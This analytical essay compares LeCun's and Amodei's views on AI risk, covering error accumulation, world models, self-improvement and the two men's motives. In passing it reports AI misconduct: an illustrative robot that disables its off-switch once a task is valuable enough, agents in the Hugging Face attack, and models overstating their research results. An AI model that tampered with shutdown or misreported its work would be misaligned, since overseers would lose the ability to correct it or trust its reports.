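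LeCun considers language models unsafe by nature, but they are already widely used, and nobody has finished the design he considers safe. His lack of worry makes sense only if language models stay too limited to do great harm until something better replaces them.

### Will there be time to correct mistakes?

LeCun expects AI to become superintelligent gradually, not suddenly when someone switches on a machine. He told The Hub that engineers will first build systems of the right general kind that are much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox where they can turn them off, and make them smarter step by step. He told Kahn that people are "not stupid enough" to give infinite power to systems they haven't thoroughly tested in sandboxes.

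Events in the summer of 2026 provide some support for this. OpenAI's agents failed while they were still fairly weak and did little harm, and the company changed its training and security afterwards. LeCun would expect progress to look like that. But the failure happened during testing, in a sandbox, at one of the world's leading AI companies. Although OpenAI hadn't given its agents infinite power, it got wrong the precaution that LeCun's confidence depends on.

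Gradual progress helps if mistakes also become visible gradually, but they may not. For example, the off-switch robot with a penalty of 1 and a guardrail that recognises tampering half the time will leave the switch alone as long as the task is worth less than 5. Engineers could raise the value from 1 to 2, then to 3 and 4, and the robot would pass every test. At 5.1 it would suddenly disable the switch, even though its capabilities had improved smoothly.

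In LeCun's design, engineers might be able to predict this, because they could read the predicted costs and watch the margin shrink. But they would have to know that persuading the owner to take a holiday was something to measure. Developers of a language model can't read its objectives this way, so they would have less information.

Bengio raised a related concern in 2019. He argued that as AI systems and the organisations that use them become more powerful, they get better at exploiting the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. Each mistake then does more damage, and society has less time to react. He was milder about this than he is now, and said that LeCun had made good points about how much control engineers have over machines. But Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in intelligence, so it could hold even if LeCun is right that there won't be one.

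### Turbojets

Jet engines have been LeCun's favourite comparison for years. He says that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, because nobody had built one, but engineers eventually made jets so reliable that people routinely cross oceans in them.

LeCun made this his main point for the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it.

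The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who says that AI must end in disaster because nobody can yet explain how to control it. But a person in 1930 who couldn't explain how to make a turbojet safe had no reason to be certain it would be, either. LeCun chose a technology that turned out well, but he also told The Hub that in the 1950s people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and gave them up as too dangerous. He expects people to give up AI too if it proves impossible to make safe.

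LeCun's own opinion of language models is the best evidence against his prediction that people will not build unsafe AI. He has called these models intrinsically unsafe since at least 2023, yet companies have kept building them, given them tools and connected them to the internet. LeCun could reply that they are unsafe only in small ways that the public tolerates, as it tolerates car accidents. That is plausible for chatbots, but it concedes that people build unsafe machines when the machines are useful enough, and a more capable AI system would be both more useful and more dangerous.

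Aircraft also became safe partly because engineers learned from crashes. LeCun mentioned in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings. After each accident, investigators could study the wreckage and manufacturers could change the design. The same method should work for most AI accidents, including the one at Hugging Face, but people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone or permanently removes them from control. Unlike a cracked wing, a planner that looks for the most efficient route to its goal may also search for a way past its guardrails.

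Engineers may also have much less time to make AI safe than they had with jets. LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, though probably not through language models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks. In that time, engineers would have to finish his design, write guardrails for things like empathy and test the result.

Byrnes thinks the two sides in Toronto were partly talking past each other. LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. A resident can reasonably say that fires hardly ever spread from one district to another, but the head of the fire department has to think about it constantly, which is why the resident is safe. LeCun talks like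 the resident, although his work on guardrails puts him in the fire department. He told The Hub, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried," a minute or two after saying that nobody knew whether it worked.

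## Are today's language models too limited to be a threat?

Language models still handle the physical world badly, as LeCun says, but they are skilled enough with software to do serious harm. LeCun argues that text teaches a machine too little about the world, that models which write word by word accumulate errors, and that nothing can plan well without predicting what its actions will do. These are reasons to doubt that language models will ever match human intelligence. LeCun also treats them as reasons not to fear the models, but they support that conclusion much less well.

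### What text leaves out

LeCun often compares the amount of data a chatbot is trained on with the amount a small child takes in. In a September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, he estimated that all the public text on the internet comes to about 20 trillion words, or roughly 100 trillion bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about one byte per second to the brain. He concluded that by the age of four, the child has taken in as much data as the chatbot. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces the keynote in Chinese.

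The transcript's figure of 60,000 waking hours for the child must be a mistake, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. A child awake 11 hours a day would be awake for about 16,000 hours in that time. At 2 million bytes a second, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes, so LeCun's conclusion still holds.

The comparison is still weaker than it sounds, because it is based on the number of bytes and not on what they contain. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas text is a condensed record of what people have found out. People born blind receive far less data than sighted people and grow up just as intelligent.

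LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving have yet to build a car that can drive itself everywhere. No robot can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time it is asked, as a ten-year-old can. Kahn reports that at Davos LeCun explained the success of language models by saying that "language is easy".

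Other researchers see similar gaps. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model produced sensible routes but did badly on detours, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys but not a map. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, who argued alongside LeCun in the Munk Debate, says that language models make many mistakes about space and physical scenes. But she also complains that "world model" has become a name for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal picture of the physical world would produce general intelligence.

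### Predicting what matters

AMI Labs builds its world models on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (AMI Labs, 2026) says the company avoids generative models because much of what sensors record is unpredictable. For example, when a camera is filming the corner of a room, a generative video model tries to predict every pixel of the next frame, but nothing in the current frame can reveal whether somebody is about to walk in.

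A JEPA predicts only a summary of the next frame. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, z, that summarises it. A predictor, F, takes the current summary and an action, a, and predicts the next summary. Training reduces the squared difference between F(z_t, a_t) and z_{t+1}, the summary of the actual next frame. Unpredictable details only add to this error, so the encoder learns to leave them out.

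The encoder could give every frame the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, prevents this with a second term that forces the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a similar encoding. Working without pixels makes planning much faster. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one JEPA model needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes.

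AMI Labs' newest version plans at several levels, as in LeCun's example of the trip to Paris. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The top level tracked the robot's position but ignored the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. It planned a rough route and passed subgoals down to the levels that moved the legs. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, which also took less computing. Adding a fourth level lowered it to 63%. In a different task, pushing a T-shaped block, three levels did badly, probably because the training recordings were too short. The team has tried the method on videos of real robots but has not yet used it to control one.

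FAIR, the laboratory LeCun founded at Meta, has taken a related design further. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15,000 hours of robot video. Given a single picture of the finished task and no special training for it, a real robot arm succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. A competing model that takes written instructions managed 53% at picking and placing but 0% at lifting, though the comparison is rough because the two models were trained so differently.

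These are good research results, and performance improved steadily as the models grew. They don't yet show that JEPA can do what language models can't, since the robot drops things too often to do the dishes. The planners in both systems also measure only how close the robot gets to its goals, without the guardrail costs that LeCun's safety argument relies on.

### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's most mathematical argument is about how language models write. A model picks one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and uses the longer text to pick the next, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it works from. In 2023 LeCun and others called such models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes that phrase and reports some support for the idea. Two language models often got the last digit of an answer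 wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that N steps all succeed is p^N. With a 1% error rate, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the system finds and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

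| Errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing errors slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A system that repairs nine errors in ten can work about ten times as long before it reaches the same chance of failure, but it will still fail at a long enough task. So if the formula described language models correctly, a weaker form of LeCun's argument would still hold.

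The chance of a flawless text doesn't fall as fast with length as LeCun's formula predicts, partly because some tokens matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, at real decision points, from the many that grammar and context almost determine. Suppose a text of 100 tokens has five key ones, each with a 20% error rate, and the rest are safe. The average error rate is 1%, and the chance of a flawless text is 0.8^5, or 33%, slightly below the 37% from LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% rate to every token. But if a text ten times as long has only twice as many key tokens, its chance is 0.8^10, or about 11%, while LeCun's formula gives 0.004%.

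The formula fits agents even less well, because an agent can notice an error and correct it. Suppose an agent writes a faulty line of code, runs a test that fails, and then fixes the line. The agent completes the task even though one of its steps was wrong. The error also changes what the agent does next, so the steps aren't independent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls p^N "only a baseline" and offers a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. Under those assumptions, an agent that never recovers gets through 100 steps about 11% of the time, compared with about 44% if its chance of recovering is 10% and about 77% if it is 50%. The error rate is the same in all three cases, so the agent's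 ability to recover matters most over a long task.

Researchers disagree about how well real agents correct their own errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analysed successful runs by agents that work through a computer's command line. In up to 44% of them, the agent made an error, diagnosed it and fixed it. Under LeCun's formula, those runs would all count as failures.

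*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. In software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and only 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Errors were not independent here either, and the dependence worked against the agents. They rarely caught their first mistake and usually carried on. Hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout, may explain some of the gap, but the finding is still close to what LeCun had in mind.

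The results are easier to reconcile if recovery depends on whether something outside the model exposes the error. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that language models reliably fix an error when told that somebody else made it, but miss the same error in their own output. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when they got an explicit error message but struggled when nothing prompted them. Programmers have compilers and tests to supply such messages, and mathematicians now have software that checks proofs line by line, but an agent planning a wedding gets no error message when it overlooks a guest.

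Errors also accumulate in world models. Zhang and colleagues say that when a world model predicts far ahead in small steps, "prediction error compounds", and they built the upper levels of their model partly to reduce the number of steps. Zholus and colleagues trained their model on its own predictions so it would learn to tolerate its mistakes. LeCun's own research group therefore treats accumulated error as something engineers can reduce, and he has no good reason to treat it as fatal in a language model.

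### The record by late 2026

A system that accumulates errors should do worst at mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. So people may have contributed more of the idea than it first appears.

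OpenAI followed this on 6 October with an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Producing such a proof is hard to describe as replaying human knowledge. Six days later in Seoul, LeCun made his exception for mathematics and software, as 박 reports.

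Progress in software has been steadier. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists the results as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but METR made the measurements. METR later found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what its tests could measure.

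If failures arrived at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, going from 30 seconds to 12 hours would mean the rate fell 1,440-fold in four years. Whether models now make fewer errors or repair more of them, the formula set no useful limit on what they could do.

LeCun's 2025 claim that language models were incapable of complex planning therefore now looks wrong. His larger forecast, that they will never reach humanlike intelligence, could still be right. In the September keynote he said that no score in mathematics or coding would get a text-trained model there. That may be true, but if no result in those fields can count against his forecast, it isn't much use for predicting what the models will do next in them.

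LeCun can also defend his critique by distinguishing pure language models from systems that add a search. His claim about pure models could then remain true however capable other systems become. But it would not cover the models that companies give tools and internet access, so it would give no reason to think those models harmless.

### Has AI begun to build better AI?

Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement has begun deserves the same treatment. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers set it out in June in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

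Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce better AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks that estimate was also somewhat too high.

Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a project that took 100 hours would still take 50 hours for the other work plus 6.25 for coding, making it only about 1.8 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

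Some of Anthropic's other results are closer to research:

- Asked to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude achieved about a threefold gain in May 2025 and a 52-fold gain by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- Anthropic gave Claude agents a problem in AI safety, which was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, though, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
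- At moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time.

Claude is good at reaching a target that someone else has set. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is less good at choosing one, and says of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American.

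Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the harder ability in October. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test was severe, since the human method had already succeeded and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fall short of it too. Even so, 2% is a very low score for Anthropic's model, given the company's claim that self-improvement has begun.

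In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the same study, says such findings seem to clash with the companies' figures because most tests set narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much of AI research. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of its danger thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

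Amodei is right if he means that AI now helps people build better AI, which then helps more. The evidence doesn't show that AI can do this work without people, or that progress is about to accelerate out of control. Amodei argued in his September essay that progress has sped up, which requires only that AI helps in this way. But a forecast of 6 to 12 months depends on how much progress has sped up, and lines of code are a poor measure of that.

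### How long until human-level AI?

Demis Hassabis, whose company competes with Anthropic, took a position between LeCun's and Amodei's at Davos in January. He said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence but gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, after perhaps one or two more breakthroughs. He thought AI still needed the ability to learn from a few examples and to learn continuously, along with longer memory and better reasoning and planning. He said coming up with an important conjecture is much harder for AI than proving one. The autumn's proofs don't refute that, because people had posed both problems.

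Those proofs changed the minds of some people, including Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

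Whether Patel or Erdil is closer to the truth depends a lot on how much other work resembles mathematics. With a proof checker, an agent can find a mistake within minutes, and it can try again thousands of times. An experiment in AI research may take weeks, and people may still disagree about what it showed. A drug trial takes years. These delays favour Erdil's longer wait for most fields. But software is much closer to mathematics, so AI could still get better at hacking very quickly even if its overall progress is slow.

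LeCun expects human-level AI in 5 to 10 years, which is sooner than Erdil's median estimate, so he isn't at the sceptical end of this range. If he is right about language models, a different kind of AI would become a concern on much the same schedule.

### Does harm require human-like intelligence?

LeCun told Handelsblatt that language models aren't intelligent and therefore aren't dangerous. In his September keynote he defined intelligence as the ability to deal with a situation one has never met before. He counts anything a system learned to do in advance as only accumulated knowledge and skill. By that definition, a machine could be an excellent hacker, and do harm, without being intelligent. The deadly virus in LeCun's 2019 debate with Russell was likewise dangerous without being intelligent.

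Hacking suits language models for the same reasons that mathematics does. The target is code, and an attempt either gets in or fails, so the agent gets immediate feedback. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a programme to find flaws before attackers do. Finding a flaw is easier than carrying out a whole attack, and here the model was working for defenders. But Anthropic says people can't repair the flaws as fast as AI finds them, which gives attackers more time to exploit them.

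Errors also matter less to an attacker than to a pilot, because an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If one agent has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step attack, ten agents that fail independently have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, the same obstacle, such as a well-designed barrier, might stop them all, so the true figure would be lower. Still, OpenAI's agents in July numbered more than a thousand, and they shared what they learned.

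LeCun's critique is relevant to extinction because an attack that killed everyone would probably have to reach beyond computers, into laboratories, factories or weapons. Feedback there is slow and expensive, and an agent's poor grasp of physical things would be a disadvantage. People might supply the missing skills, knowingly or not, so this obstacle wouldn't necessarily prevent an attack. A swarm that seized much of the internet, as Amodei fears, would need far less understanding of the physical world. AMI Labs is also trying to give machines the understanding that LeCun says they lack. If it succeeds, he will have to rely on his guardrails for safety instead.

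## Do effective altruism or commercial interests explain the warnings?

Effective altruism (EA) and commercial interests both partly explain the warnings, but neither shows that the warnings are false. Amodei has closer ties to EA than his denials suggest, and Anthropic would profit from some of the rules it wants. But LeCun's claim that Amodei wants to outlaw open-weight models doesn't match what Anthropic has proposed for them.

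LeCun has explained Amodei's warnings in two rather different ways. One is that Amodei believes a false doctrine he learned from effective altruism, and the other is that he exaggerates the danger to get open models banned. If Amodei believes what he says, his worries should predate his company, and he should keep warning when it costs him money. If he is exaggerating, he should warn when it is profitable, and his proposals should hurt his competitors more than him.

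### Amodei's links to effective altruism

EA became an organised movement in February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. At first the movement was best known for urging people to give to charities that demonstrably help the world's poor. Techdirt's hostile *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses it of attracting people with its work on poverty and then turning them towards AI doom. Even if that is true, someone could have joined to help fund malaria nets without having any opinion about AI.

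Amodei has signed effective altruism's best-known pledge, to give at least 10% of his income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, published a 2019 post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence unit combined. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thanks Beckstead, among others, for comments on drafts.

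Holden Karnofsky is the closest link between effective altruism and Anthropic. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and married Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported after Anthropic hired him that he had once shared a home with Dario. At Anthropic, he led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. Dario Amodei was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

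So LeCun has good grounds for saying that Amodei is closer to the effective altruism (EA) movement than he likes to admit. Amodei can still honestly deny being an adherent, since a person can give to charity and have EA friends without accepting the movement's whole outlook. But LeCun's later claim that EA "basically owns Anthropic" is wrong if he meant it literally. Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each of the seven founders held about 1.8% of the company, or roughly 13% between them. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, other investors bought its stake for $884 million, which helped repay FTX's customers.

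People close to EA also disagree about Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that fiercely attacked Anthropic's draft AI bill in October. Yet Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is roughly the reverse of LeCun's view that the movement controls Anthropic.

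Effective altruism may well have shaped Amodei's fears, but people also learn most of their true beliefs from others. His 2016 paper on accidents dealt with ordinary faults in machine learning, and his September essay relies on the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI research. Readers can check those reasons regardless of who first persuaded him to worry.

The EA links matter more for the independence of the people who evaluate Anthropic. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but evaluators who share a company's outlook can still share its blind spots. That is a good reason to recruit some evaluators from outside EA.

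### Does Anthropic want open models banned?

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration was considering restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models, and Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that refused to sign.

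A company's commercial interest evidently doesn't settle which side it takes. Anthropic's refusal to sign looks self-interested, because it sells access to closed models and would gain if cheap open ones disappeared. But Google and OpenAI, its biggest rivals in that business, signed.

Amodei gave his reasons in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute.

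In the same post, Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, which some officials were reportedly considering. He argued that it would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. His opposition is the best evidence against the simple form of LeCun's accusation, because anyone scheming to outlaw open models had an unusually good opportunity that month.

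A weaker form of the commercial argument still holds, because restrictions that stop short of a ban can favour closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that Anthropic wants narrower restrictions of this kind. If the law required every powerful model to pass a test of whether users can get its help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic could pass partly by filtering requests on its own servers. The same test would be much harder for an open model, which would have to be harmless without its safeguards because people who download it can remove them. Amodei's other two requests, for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, would mainly burden China, whose companies dominate open-weight models.

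Whether this is regulatory capture depends on whether the danger is real. The harder test is justified if open models could help people make biological weapons. Otherwise, it is a needless barrier that benefits Anthropic. LeCun therefore can't use the charge of capture to prove that the danger is exaggerated, because he has to assume that it is exaggerated to make the charge.

Researchers can also modify and study open models more freely than closed ones, a benefit Amodei mentions only briefly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Rules that kept such models off the market could hold back safety research too. In Amodei's favour, Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio on training methods that might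 make open models safer to release, which suggests that it doesn't want to eliminate them.

Its proposals also spare small companies. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

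AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, so it would probably be exempt unless it spent almost all of that money in a year. LeCun has complained that big technology companies use regulation to keep out newcomers, but this threshold would protect newcomers like his own company.

Regulation could give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. When it endorsed SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading companies already followed. A company gives up little by supporting a rule it already follows, while any competitor that doesn't follow it has to change its practices. But a company that sincerely believed in those practices would also adopt them first and then ask for a law.

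### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is useful evidence because it shows what the company asked for privately.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

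*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), an article in Transformer, finds that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the opinion of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override some state laws on advanced AI. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research.

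An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been making since June. But in his June essay Amodei called for private evaluators "authorized and inspected" by the government, and he compared the system to US aircraft regulation. Letting evaluators certify themselves is a much weaker safeguard. On this point Anthropic was asking for less in private than its chief executive had asked for in public, and that is the most damaging evidence about the company's motives in this dispute.

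But it is poor evidence for LeCun's particular theory. According to Hashim, nothing in the draft singles out open models, and making it hard for the government to block a model protects open models too. A company that wanted its rivals' models outlawed would want blocking to be easy. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic mainly feared that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic itself. The company had reason to fear this, because an export-control order from the Trump administration earlier in the year had led it to take two of its newest models offline for everyone.

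After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. In his November essay Amodei asked for considerably tougher legislation, including limits on the speed of self-improvement. It isn't clear whether he had changed his mind, had never been happy with the draft or was responding to the criticism.

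### What Anthropic gains and loses

Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. It went public in November, raising about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to the Associated Press. Kahn (2026) reported in August that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue.

Warnings can help Anthropic's business even if no law results. Amodei's idea of a race to the top depends on a reputation for safety attracting staff and customers, so he can't also present that reputation as a pure sacrifice. Slowing down could suit Anthropic too if every company slowed by the same amount, because the leader would stay ahead. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

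But the warnings have also made Anthropic powerful enemies. Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing'*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno attacked Amodei's "alarmist approach" in October, when the company was preparing to sell its shares. Some technologists blamed Anthropic's talk of danger for the export order. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks had been making a version of the EA charge since at least 2025, when he alleged a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to turn the public against AI. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) notes that an opposing group planned to spend $125 million.

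These costs are real, but they and the six-week training delay are small for a company of this size. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has admitted to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". From this record, he appears to believe his warnings but to let them slow his company only a little.

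Personal greed explains less than it might seem to, because all seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If Amodei still holds 1.8% of the company, his shares were worth about $31 billion after the first day's trading. He would give away $25 billion of that and keep $6 billion. He would still be very rich, and planning to give away $25 billion also gives him a reason to want the shares to stay valuable.

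LeCun's own remarks are hard to reconcile with a commercial explanation of the warnings. In October he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. In May he said that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026). He could hold both views if he thinks that claims that AI is powerful attract customers but claims that it is deadly repel them. In that case, a desire for sales explains predictions that AI will replace office workers much better than it explains warnings of extinction.

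### What LeCun gains

LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which has its own commercial interest in the dispute. Investors put $1.03 billion into the company, betting that world models will reason as well as people and that language models never will. If language models do reach that level, AMI loses much of its purpose. LeCun's claim that language models are intrinsically unsafe also helps the company, because AMI presents its own systems as controllable.

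LeCun's lack of worry about extinction is harder to explain this way. A general slowdown might delay AMI along with everyone else, but the company could just as easily advertise itself as the way to prevent extinction. LeCun also dismissed the danger for years before AMI existed. He was working for Meta then, which released open-weight models and had its own reasons to dislike restrictions on them. But he criticised language models even while Meta was spending heavily on them.

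Amodei's worries are also older than his company, since he published the paper on accidents five years before he founded Anthropic. Each man built a business around something he already believed, so his business can't have caused the original belief, but it has made that belief much harder to give up.

### When is a motive evidence?

A person's motive matters when others have to take their word for something. How much an expert's warning should raise a reader's estimate of a danger depends on how likely the expert would have been to give the warning if the danger were not real.

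| The expert | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Reader's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Gains something by warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 50% |

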